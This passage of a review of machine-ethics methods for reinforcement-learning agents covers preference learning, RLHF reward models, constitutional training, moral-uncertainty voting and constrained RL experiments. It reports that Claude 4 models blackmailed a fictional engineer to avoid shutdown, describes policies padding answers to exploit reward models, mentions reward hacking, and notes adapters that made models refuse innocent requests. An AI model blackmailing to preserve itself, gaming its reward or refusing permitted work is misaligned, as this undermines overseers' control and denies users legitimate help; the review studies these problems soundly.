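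The result is weaker evidence about learning from people. The demonstrations came from a program that Noothigattu and colleagues had trained with a penalty of 1,000 points per ghost eaten, and 3% of the moves were random to imitate human error. They also gave the learner "ghosts eaten" as one of four features, so it had only four numbers to find. In an open environment, nobody can list every feature that might matter morally. Knoks and Slavkovik add that the learned reward mixes the ban with ordinary aims such as winning, so it gives no principled basis for calling the behaviour moral.

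Real demonstrators may have bad habits. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore has the same weakness as Wu and Lin's ethics shaping, which assumes that most human conduct is ethical.

### Learning from comparisons

People may disapprove of things they do themselves, and they can judge behaviour they couldn't demonstrate. Preference learning uses these judgements. A person sees two episodes, $A$ and $B$, and says which is better. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between their utilities into a probability:

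$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{U(A)}}{e^{U(A)} + e^{U(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(A)-U(B))}}.$$

Suppose a utility function gives 1 point for each achievement in a survival game and −3 for each cow killed. Episode $A$ has five achievements and no cows killed, for a utility of 5. Episode $B$ has six achievements and one cow killed, for a utility of 3. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that a person will prefer $A$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%. Training starts from people's actual choices and adjusts the utility function to make those choices as probable as possible.

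*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines comparisons with demonstrations. It first uses inverse reinforcement learning to extract a separate reward from each demonstrator. It then looks for weights $w$ that determine how much each of these rewards, and the task reward, should count. The agent asks a person which of two of its own episodes they prefer, and uses the answer to update a probability distribution over the weights by the Bradley–Terry formula, with $U(\tau) = w \cdot r(\tau)$ for an episode $\tau$ with reward totals $r(\tau)$. The method picks pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

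Peschl and colleagues tested this in a simulated burning building with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The task reward covered only the fire, and 50 demonstrations showed rescues. They compared MORAL with a method that learns one reward from comparisons alone.

| Method | Comparisons | People saved (of 6) | Firefighting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Comparisons alone | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

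MORAL needed far fewer comparisons, but it also had the demonstrations and the task reward, which the other method lacked. Again, no people took part; trained agents produced the demonstrations, and a formula answered the questions. People's answers will be less consistent. When Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with random ones in a second environment, the agent's behaviour moved sharply away from the intended priorities.

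In that environment, an agent delivers parcels, helps people and cleans floors, and it breaks any vase it steps on. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. In one test without the delivery reward, a malicious judge always preferred the episode with more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because the rewards learned from both demonstrators penalised breaking vases and MORAL doesn't allow negative weights.

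The same feature would preserve a bad habit that all the demonstrators shared. If they all broke vases for convenience, every learned reward would favour breaking them, and so would every weighted sum of those rewards. A conscientious judge could not correct this by answering comparisons, because MORAL uses the answers only to settle disagreements between demonstrators.

### Reward models for language models

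Developers of language models use comparisons on a much larger scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a system with three parts. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well on the reward model without drifting too far from its starting point. With $x$ as the prompt and $y$ as the answer, the last step maximises

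$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\psi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_\psi$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from it.

The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and training pushes the policy to score highly on it. It learned from people's comparisons of answers from an earlier policy, but the new policy may write answers unlike any they saw. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the reward-model generalisation gap. For instance, if people tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may have learned to reward length itself, and the policy can exploit this by padding its answers.

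Disagreement between raters causes a different error. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an honest answer to a flattering one and 40% prefer the reverse. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a utility difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. It would give the same figure if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose honesty 60% of the time. The agent therefore cannot distinguish a deep moral division from a trivial matter of taste, and a modest gain on something else can outweigh either.

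Using one reward model for everyone also works poorly when people want different things. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could pick the answer that suited a particular user's preferences, and the best succeeded only 49% of the time. The test concerned language style, so it is only indirect evidence about ethics. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers a new group's preferences from a few examples. When the examples included only people's choices, a systematic error remained, but adding the time people took to answer allowed the model to adapt. This would make sense if people answer faster when they feel more strongly.

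Even if people's preferences could be measured better, someone would still have to decide whose preferences should count. Abel and colleagues suggested that an agent could learn from either one responsible teacher or some combination of everyone's preferences. A single teacher can be wrong, and combining preferences requires deciding how much weight to give people with incompatible moral views.

### Written principles instead of ratings

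In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by written principles, so developers need fewer human ratings. The principles can still come from people. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) draws them from the reasons people give for their choices and from their general values. Survey participants strongly preferred the resulting set to one produced by an earlier method. Models trained on the two sets scored about the same on benchmarks, but the new set put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

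Written principles help when harmful acts are too rare in the data for an agent to learn to avoid them from demonstrations or comparisons. In the vase world, the method that used comparisons alone failed to learn to avoid vases when the preferences mostly concerned helping or cleaning. Peschl and colleagues suspect that episodes with few broken vases seldom came up for comparison. Similarly, if an agent commits a serious violation in one episode out of 1,000, only about two random pairs in 1,000 will contrast an episode that contains it with one that doesn't.

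A designer can add examples of violations, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did by having their recommender's choices marked as allowed or forbidden during training. Collecting examples this way is harmless when the agent recommends films, but not when the violation is a killing. A text can describe a killing and explain why it is wrong without anyone committing one.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for language models on artificial documents consistent with a set of principles. The add-ons made the models better at resisting attempts to talk them into harmful behaviour, although the training data contained no such attempts. Increasing the add-ons' strength also made the models less willing to help with innocent requests.

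### Does the standard carry over?

An agent in an open environment will meet situations its teachers never considered. Knoks and Slavkovik count this among the main problems with human feedback, since moral behaviour learned in one environment may not carry over to another. They also object that the only justification the agent can give for its decisions is that they maximised reward.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, address both complaints by training models to apply whatever principles they receive. A trained model drafts an answer, criticises it against the principles and revises it if necessary, leaving a written record. The models were trained on 125 principles and tested on new ones. Across five models, the judge preferred the trained model's answers in 82.5–94.7% of comparisons with a model that only received the principles as instructions.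 The trained models also did better on medical and financial ethics, and serious violations became rarer.

This is good evidence that models can learn to apply unfamiliar principles to written answers, although the judge was also a language model. Bell and colleagues had checked its judgements against human ones.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how a model behaves when it has to act. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' training on human feedback was ordinary conversation without tools. The researchers think this training left a gap, and that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned from human text, including stories about dangerous AI.

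Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misconduct in three test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the reward model worked even less well, probably because that model judged such situations poorly. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

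A very different set of examples achieved the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice in line with Anthropic's written principles, but never had to resist temptation itself. Misconduct stayed at 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles better, so the quality of the advice mattered a lot.

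An agent can do well on tests similar to its training and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Opus 4.5 showed no misconduct on the original tests, though Kutasov and colleagues caution that other scenarios might still produce harmful behaviour.

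In their experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of teaching the principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, and they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward in environments that encourage it.

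## What should an agent do when ethical requirements conflict?

An agent that has learned people's principles still has to act when those principles conflict. In the usual example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the agent can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Utilitarianism, which judges an action by its effect on everyone's well-being, favours diverting the trolley. Many versions of deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, forbid this because the agent would then cause a death instead of failing to prevent five.

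Some researchers divide the agent's belief among several moral theories and let each theory influence the decision. Others rank the requirements in lexicographic order, with the most important first.

### Why moral scores can't simply be added

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give their agent a credence in each theory, meaning a degree of belief, and the credences add up to 1. Theory $i$ scores each step with its own reward function $W_i$. The simplest way to combine the theories is to weight each score by its credence $C_i$ and add them up:

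$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i\, W_i(s,a,s').$$

The result is an ordinary reward, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. But the agent's choice then depends on the units of each theory's scores.

| Theory | Divert (1 dies) | Do nothing (5 die) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology, multiplied by ten | −10 | 0 |

With 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −3, so the agent diverts it. If the designer uses the last row for deontology, diverting scores −4.6 and the agent does nothing. Both deontology rows describe the same preferences. The utilitarian scores count deaths, while the deontological scores measure something like responsibility for causing them, and there is no known way to convert between the two.

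When an agent weights ethical theories by its credence in them, a theory that assigns very large values can decide the outcome even if the agent gives it little credence. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and the left room has four residents, with a 50% chance that they are at home. Utilitarianism scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, while deontology scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in deontology, but the credence-weighted sums are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so it goes right.

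Szabo and colleagues suggest using the credence-weighted median score instead, which a theory with 1% credence can't dominate. With only two theories, though, the median is always the score from the theory with more than half the credence, however little that theory's scores differ between options.

### Letting theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman instead propose a principle they call proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. They developed two voting methods based on this principle.

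In Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network that votes on the agent's actions. At every step, the network votes for or against each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting by credence. Votes use up a budget that is the same for every theory and must last the whole episode. Each network learns by reinforcement learning to use its budget to maximise its own theory's score. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no voter could do better by changing only its own votes.

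Variance voting leaves no room for such tactics, because it calculates the votes directly from each theory's scores:

$$\text{vote}_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

As in Nash voting, the action with the highest credence-weighted total wins.

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected total score under theory $i$ after action $a$, and $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of these totals over all actions. The denominator $\sigma_i$ measures how much the theory's scores differ between actions, averaged over the states the agent encounters. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten multiplies both its numerator and denominator by ten, so its vote stays the same.

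The double trolley problem shows how the methods differ. The agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit $X$ people.

| Theory | Push (1 harmed) | Divert (2 harmed) | Do nothing ($X$ harmed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | $-X$ |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

In training, $X$ varied evenly between 1 and 10. If we treat the problem as a single choice, $\sigma$ is about 2.3 for utilitarianism and 1.7 for deontology. The averages $\mu_i$ don't affect which action wins, so we can leave them out. With $X = 5$ and equal credences, diverting scores

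$$0.5 \times \frac{-2}{2.3} + 0.5 \times \frac{-1}{1.7} \approx -0.7,$$

while pushing scores about −1.4 and doing nothing about −1.1. The agent diverts the trolley, although neither theory likes that option best. By the same calculation, it diverts whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between about 31% and 80%. Below that range it does nothing, and above it the agent pushes.

Under Nash voting, each network does best by putting its whole budget on its theory's top-ranked option, so the top-ranked option of the theory with more credence wins. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, the Nash-voting agent either pushed or did nothing and, apart from minor artefacts, never diverted. The variance-voting agent diverted when the credences were fairly similar, and did so more readily as $X$ increased.

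### What each voting method gives up

The stakes also had no effect on Nash voting in the classic problem. The theory with more credence won whether the trolley threatened two people or ten. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and couldn't foresee the stakes of the second, the networks learned to save some of their voting budget if the stakes of the first were low, so the stakes then affected the decision.

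Variance voting responded to the stakes only because $X$ varied. If an agent always faced the same two-option dilemma, dividing by the typical spread would turn every theory's votes into +1 and −1, no matter how many lives were at risk. How strongly an agent responds to an emergency therefore depends on what other situations it has encountered.

Giving the agent an option that nobody wants causes a worse problem. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic trolley problem, which utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10. This widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and five becomes tiny by comparison. If the problem is again treated as a single choice, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from five people rises from about 57% to 89%. In the experiments, adding this action often changed the agent's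 choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, although the agent never chose doomsday.

A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that some fault of this kind is unavoidable. Two reasonable requirements for a voting system are that it never picks an option when every voter prefers some other one, and that adding a losing option never changes the winner. Arrow showed that a system without randomness can meet both only if a single voter always decides. Variance voting meets the first requirement but not the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting meets the second but not the first, but they have no proof.

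Choosing between ethical theories at random is a dangerous way to get around the theorem. Suppose that at every step the agent picks a theory with probability equal to its credence, then obeys it. If a theory with 0.1% credence recommends causing a catastrophe at every step, the agent has a 95% chance of causing one within 3,000 steps.

Ethical conflicts are harder to handle when they span several decisions. In another version of the problem, the agent can push the large man only after lying to a guard. The lie does not matter under utilitarianism but is a minor wrong under deontology. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that each theory will also determine the agent's next action, which made the utilitarian vote for lying too strong. The agent often lied, but the utilitarian vote for pushing then lost, so the agent did wrong without saving anyone. Basing each theory's estimates on what the agent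 actually does next nearly eliminated this behaviour.

These experiments illustrate the methods' properties well, but they are poor evidence that the methods are reliable. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once. Nash voting was often unstable, and in unstable cases they judged by eye which stage of training best represented the result.

Theories can also be combined without voting. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses hypothetical retrospection, which evaluates how defensible a decision would look from each of its possible outcomes. The paper applies this procedure to deciding whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

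### Ranking norms

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, resolve conflicts by putting norms in order of priority. They define a norm by four things:

- a label for a morally important pattern, such as "a push that harms someone";
- a measure $\rho(\pi)$, from 0 to 1, of how far policy $\pi$ shows this pattern;
- a force, which is a number that sets the norm's priority;
- whether the norm requires or prohibits the pattern.

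A policy's score $M$ on a norm is $\rho$ if the norm requires the pattern and $1-\rho$ if it prohibits it. No two norms may have the same force, so the designer can always arrange them in a single order, called a Morality Chain. The overall score of a policy on a chain of $k$ norms, with the most important first, is a weighted average:

$$\mathcal{M}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i M_i(\pi)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\Big).$$

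The number $\beta$ is the smallest difference that should count. With two norms and $\beta = 0.01$, the lower norm has a weight of 1 and the higher one a weight of $(1+1)/0.01 = 200$. An improvement of one percentage point on the higher norm is then worth 2, while perfect behaviour on the lower norm is worth 1. The weights grow quickly with the length of the chain, and in a chain of seven norms the top one has a weight of about two trillion.

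In the PushOrSwitch dilemma, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent acts. The agent can flip a switch so that the trolley kills three others instead, or push one bystander into its path. The table shows how each choice scores under the two possible orders.

| Choice | Deaths | "Avoid direct harm" first | "Minimise deaths" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
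| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Each order of priority leads to a clear recommendation, but the scores are hard to interpret. When avoiding direct harm comes first, an agent that lets five people die scores only 0.002 less than one that limits the deaths to three. When minimising deaths comes first, even the best choice scores only 0.796.

Because the score is a weighted sum, it only approximates a lexicographic order. If two policies differ by less than half a percentage point on the higher norm, the lower norm can still determine which is preferred. By contrast, the agents in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* follow their rankings exactly.

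### How trained agents scored

Rosen and colleagues built 98 problems from 11 map layouts, with different combinations of humans, animals and robots at risk. The agent moves around a grid, pulls levers and pushes characters. It earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 100 if it comes to harm.

They tested four chains. The "utility" chain minimises the number of humans harmed, then animals, then robots. The "dual-process" chain is named after a psychological theory that people combine a quick aversion to direct harm with slower reasoning about consequences. For each kind of victim, it ranks avoiding direct harm above minimising the number harmed. The other two chains are versions of these that add the agent's own safety as a fairly low priority. These are some of the results, averaged over the different combinations of victims.

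| Chain and dilemma | Task reward only | Lagrangian | Constrained policy optimisation | Shaped reward | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-process with agent harm, PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 | 0.955 |
| Dual-process, PushOrSwitch | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 | 0.467 |
| Utility, PushOrSwitch | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.946 | 0.249 |
| Utility, Switch7 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 | 0.051 |

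In the first row, the highest norm prohibits harming others by direct action, and it determines about 99% of the score. The unconstrained agent scored 0.192, so it broke this norm in about four out of five episodes. It was good at protecting itself, which the task reward encouraged. The random agent scored 0.955, probably because it was seldom in a position to push anyone into danger. Under the utility chain, where inaction lets others die, random agents scored between 0.05 and 0.54.

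The Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty during training, scored below the random agent in 13 of the 14 comparisons that Rosen and colleagues report. It did no better than the unconstrained agent in ten of them. Constrained policy optimisation scored below the random agent in only two.

Part of the explanation may be that both methods had to keep the moral cost at zero. Every choice in the PushOrSwitch dilemma above kills somebody, so no policy can meet that limit, but the theory behind the Lagrangian method assumes that some policy can. Constrained policy optimisation focuses on reducing the cost whenever it is over the limit, which is sensible even when the limit can't be met. The Lagrangian method might do better with a limit that some policy can meet, so its low scores are weak evidence against constraints in general.

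The shaped agent had the highest score in all 14 comparisons. Its reward was the task reward minus 50 times the moral cost, which came from the same chain that Rosen and colleagues used to score the agent. The two constrained methods also received this cost signal, so the comparison with them is fair. But the result shows only that an agent can learn to follow a ranking after its designers have translated it into numbers. The agent didn't have to work out which events mattered morally or how much.

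The translation also has a gap, because breaking a norm such as "do not push" adds to the cost only the first time in an episode. An agent that has already pushed one person can push another without adding to the cost under that norm, although a separate norm still counts the number of people harmed.

### What a ranking leaves out

Because every norm must have a different force, a chain can't represent two duties of equal weight. Rosen and colleagues mention Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the resistance and caring for his mother. A designer would have to rank one duty above the other, and the agent would neglect the lower duty whenever they conflicted. Equal claims of the same kind are easier to handle. If two strangers are drowning and the agent can save only one, both rescues are equally good under a single norm about the number of deaths.

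A strict ranking also rules out trade-offs that most people would accept. If avoiding direct harm ranks first, with weights of 200 to 1, an agent would refuse a 1% risk of directly harming someone even if taking that risk were certain to save all five people on the track. Under an exact ranking, which is stricter still, Neufeld and colleagues' self-driving car would stay in its garage. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider exact rankings appropriate only for aims that people would never trade against each other, and say such cases may be less common in practice.

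Exact rankings have a mathematical advantage over constraints. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with an exact ranking, in a finite environment and under mild conditions, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Under a constraint, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, and it may depend on where the agent starts.

A ranking does not settle the disagreement between moral theories either. The four chains lead to different verdicts on the same push, and someone has to choose one chain before training. Voting at least lets the designer represent the disagreement, although someone still has to set the credences.

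### Trolley problems and open environments

A trolley problem gives the agent a short list of options with known consequences, and begins when it is too late to prevent the dilemma. In an open environment, an agent can often avoid the conflict by acting earlier. For example, a starving agent next to a cow in Craftax has to choose between its own survival and the cow's, but it could have avoided this choice by planting a sapling for food early enough. Good planning may therefore prevent more harm than a good rule for resolving conflicts, but trolley-style tests barely measure planning.

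An agent could also steer itself into conflicts. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that under Nash voting, one theory's network might create situations with high stakes for another theory, so that the other theory's network uses up its voting budget. They did not test this, and their small grids offer little opportunity for it.

People's answers to simple dilemmas may also be a poor guide to what they would want in more complicated situations. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) put the firefighting robot in a hospital during a blockade. It can save either one patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which a small robot can't predict well in a hurry. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism for the insulin room, in one calculation from 60% to 13%, and leave it at 60% for the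 patient's room.

This adjustment is reasonable, but it can make the agent choose an action that all its theories rank lower. Suppose one theory scores action A at 10 and action B at 11, and another scores them at 1 and 2, so both prefer B. If the context gives the first theory 90% credence for A and 10% for B, with the rest going to the second theory, A scores 9.1 and B scores 2.9. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a fault. The choice of A would still be hard to justify to people who hold either theory.

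The biggest practical obstacle is that someone has to supply moral scores for whatever happens. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest adding such scores to existing video games, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their text adventures. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) uses a language model instead. For each of five moral outlooks, the model divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions, and the combined beliefs become an extra reward. This puts all the outlooks on one scale, but these beliefs are probabilities, which measure confidence in an action rather than how much is at stake.

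Dubey and colleagues report that in Wu and Lin's milk-fetching task, an agent using the method comforted 63% more crying babies and disturbed 60% fewer sleeping ones, with a route only 5% longer. They also found that performance can decline in spatially complex settings.

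## Which methods hold up in an open world?

Most of the experiments so far used small grids or single decisions. In August 2026, Singh and colleagues compared four methods in Craftax, using the same learning algorithm and violation counter for each. They trained each agent for a billion steps and repeated every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 183 training runs.

### Three dilemmas and four methods

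Each dilemma forbids something that should help the agent score:

- In No Killing, the agent commits a violation when it kills a cow, snail or bat. It can farm instead.
- In Sustainability, every unit of wood after the eighth in an episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, the agent commits a violation when it kills a hostile creature that was more than five squares away. Closer kills count as self-defence.

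The four training methods were:

- A fixed penalty of 10 points per violation. One version also ends the episode at the first violation, another ends it at the fourth, and a third lets it continue.
- A weighted sum, which multiplies that penalty by a weight from 0.1 to 10, so a violation costs between 1 and 100 points.
- The Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average number of violations below a limit.
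- A per-episode utility, which counts an episode's return only if its violations stay within a budget.

Singh and colleagues then ran every trained agent for about 2,400 episodes per setting in a version of the game where violations had no effect on reward and never ended the episode. They counted kills by comparing which creatures were alive before and after each step, because Craftax's achievement records register only the first kill of each species.

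### Average utility and per-episode utility

Let $R$ be the task return of an episode, $v$ its number of violations and $u(R,v)$ a utility that combines them. A designer can apply $u$ to a policy's average results or to each episode separately:

$$V_{\text{average}} = u\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R],\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[v]\big), \qquad V_{\text{episode}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(R,v)\big].$$

The technical names are scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. Suppose two agents both earn a return of 34 in each of ten episodes. Agent A commits one violation in every episode, while agent B commits ten in one episode and none in the others.

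| Rule applied to each episode | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1 point per violation | 33 | 33 |
| The same, but the return counts for nothing if violations exceed one | 33 | 29.6 |

Under the second rule, B scores 34 in nine episodes and −10 in the bad one, for an average of 29.6. If the designer applied this rule to the averages instead, B would still score 33, because both agents average one violation per episode, which is within the budget.

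A weighted sum, like any fixed penalty, can't tell the two agents apart. If each violation costs $c$ points, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R - cv] = \mathbb{E}[R] - c\,\mathbb{E}[v],$$

so only the averages matter, and average utility and per-episode utility are identical when $u$ is a weighted sum.

Some policies are also never optimal under a weighted sum, whatever the value of $c$. Suppose one policy earns 37 points with one violation per episode on average, another earns 31 with none, and a third earns 33 with 0.5 on average. The third beats the second only if $c$ is below 4 and beats the first only if $c$ is above 8, so it is never the best. Average performance doesn't suffer, because alternating between the other two policies earns 34 points with the same 0.5 violations. But if the third policy never commits more than one violation in an episode and the first sometimes commits five, a designer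 might well prefer the third.

Singh and colleagues' per-episode utility is

$$u(R,v) = \sigma\big(12(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - \rho v,$$

where $k$ is the budget, $\rho$ is the charge per violation and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. With a budget of one, it multiplies the return by 0.998 after one violation and by 0.002 after two. At a charge of 1 point per violation, an episode with a return of 34 therefore scores about 32.9 with one violation and −1.9 with two.

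During training, the agent's reward at each step is the change in this utility. If it has 20 points and one violation, a second violation lowers its utility from about 19 to −2, so the reward for that step is about −21. The right action depends on what has already happened in the episode, so the agent's observation includes its running totals of points and violations.

### What happened in No Killing

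The unconstrained agent, which killed in 95% of episodes, earned a mean return of 37.1. Every method could nearly eliminate the killing, but doing so lowered the mean return by 5 to 6 points, or about 16%. The methods were practically indistinguishable in average return and average violations, as expected from the mathematics.

A designer who wants no killing therefore has little reason to use a complicated method. The fixed penalty without early endings earned 31.8 points, and the agent killed in 1% of episodes. The strict per-episode utility, with a budget of zero, earned 30.9 points, and the share of episodes with a killing rounded to 0%. At about 330 steps per episode, the published rates come to roughly eight deaths per 1,000 episodes for the fixed penalty and two for the strict utility. The fixed penalty of 10 points easily outweighs the roughly 2.5 points gained from a violation.

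The methods differed more when the designer tolerated some killing. This table compares agents with fairly similar returns.

| Method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one kill | Worst-decile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, 1 point per violation | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

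The worst-decile mean is the average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes. The per-episode agent stayed within its budget in 99.6% of episodes and never killed three creatures in a single episode.

The per-episode objective is a more likely explanation for this result than the agent's access to its running totals, which the other agents lacked. To test the effect of the totals, Singh and colleagues also gave them to agents trained on a weighted sum. The totals alone made little difference: one such agent had a worst-decile mean of 1.12 at a return of 32.5, compared with 1.18 at a return of 32.9 for an ordinary weighted-sum agent. However, the control agent's return was almost two points below that of the agent with the per-episode objective.

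### How much better is the per-episode agent?

The comparison with the weighted sum exaggerates the Lagrangian agent's advantage. Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to the weighted-sum agent because that agent has a higher return. But it earned the higher return by killing more creatures, roughly 900 per 1,000 episodes compared with about 500 for the Lagrangian agent. With the next heavier penalty, the weighted sum's worst-decile mean was only 1.18. A penalty weight between these two would probably have given a fairer match and a smaller gap.

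The per-episode agent's results were closer to the Lagrangian agent's. It killed more than once in only about nine fewer episodes per 1,000. It still killed in about half its episodes (48% in one table, 56% in another). If 56% is right, it killed more creatures overall than the Lagrangian agent, which killed in 48% of episodes.

This follows from the utility's design. The first kill adds about 2.5 points and carries a penalty of 1, so the agent gains by killing once. Singh and colleagues set the penalty low to test whether the agent would stop at its limit. The result shows that the agent can obey a numerical limit, but this limit permits a kill in every episode.

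They argue that good conduct in one episode can't undo harm in another. That is true, but an average count doesn't cancel any deaths. It just doesn't show how they are distributed. If each death is equally bad, two deaths in one episode are no worse than one death in each of two episodes, and the average is the right measure. A per-episode budget makes more sense when concentrated harm is worse than the same harm spread out, such as when an agent could fell the last trees in a forest, or when it serves a different person in each episode and nobody should bear most of the harm.

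Larger budgets worked less well. With a budget of four, the per-episode agent had a return of 33.2 and a worst-decile mean of 2.10. The weighted-sum agent had almost the same worst-decile mean, 2.20, and a return two points higher. Discounting may be part of the reason, because the step-by-step rewards add up exactly to the episode's utility only when they are not discounted. Singh and colleagues estimate that their discount factor of 0.99 biased returns by up to 3 or 4 points, as much as most of the differences between methods.

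### The other two dilemmas

In Sustainability, the unconstrained agent took about five units of wood too many per episode. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had a worst-decile mean of 1.14, while the Lagrangian agent with the nearest return had 3.73. The per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent.

This gap is much wider than in No Killing, but the evidence is weaker. The Lagrangian agent must have averaged at least 1.1 violations per episode, so it may have taken more wood overall. The per-episode agent also had little incentive to use its budget, since an extra unit of wood added about 1.1 points and subtracted 1.

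Its two figures are also hard to reconcile. If 10% of all its episodes contained at least two violations, the worst tenth would average at least two, not 1.14. Both can be right only if they are averages over the three seeds and one seed did far worse than the others. Singh and colleagues report that one Sustainability seed collapsed, which may explain the mismatch.

In the Proportional Force dilemma, the agent killed a distant hostile creature only about once in 200 episodes even without any penalty, so this dilemma can't show which method prevents such kills. The rule is also crude, because shooting back at a distant archer counts as a violation.

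Learned utilities did show a weakness in the dilemma. Singh and colleagues had also trained a small neural network to imitate their stated rule, using the Bradley–Terry method on pairs of episodes labelled according to that rule. In No Killing, where the example episodes contained up to 11 violations, agents trained on the learned utility earned a return of 31.1, almost the same as the 30.9 earned by agents trained on the strict stated utility.

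In Proportional Force, the network learned from example episodes with at most one violation each. For two episodes with a return of 40, it scored the one with three violations at −21.9 and the one with a single violation at −26.2, so it ranked the worse episode higher. The agent trained on these scores earned 35.2 points, compared with 36.7 for the stated utility. That difference could be chance, because the first agent's results varied by 4.5 points either way. The reversed ranking is a clearer failure, and it could occur wherever serious violations are missing from the data.

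All these results come from one game, with three seeds per setting. The agents played only a small part of it, and a return of 37 out of a possible 226 points leaves most of the game's later temptations untested. Singh and colleagues also gave every method a nearly perfect detector, which misses a kill only if a new creature takes the dead one's place in the game's memory within the same step. Building such a detector may be the hardest part of the problem outside a simulator.

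### Does ethics need more than one reward?

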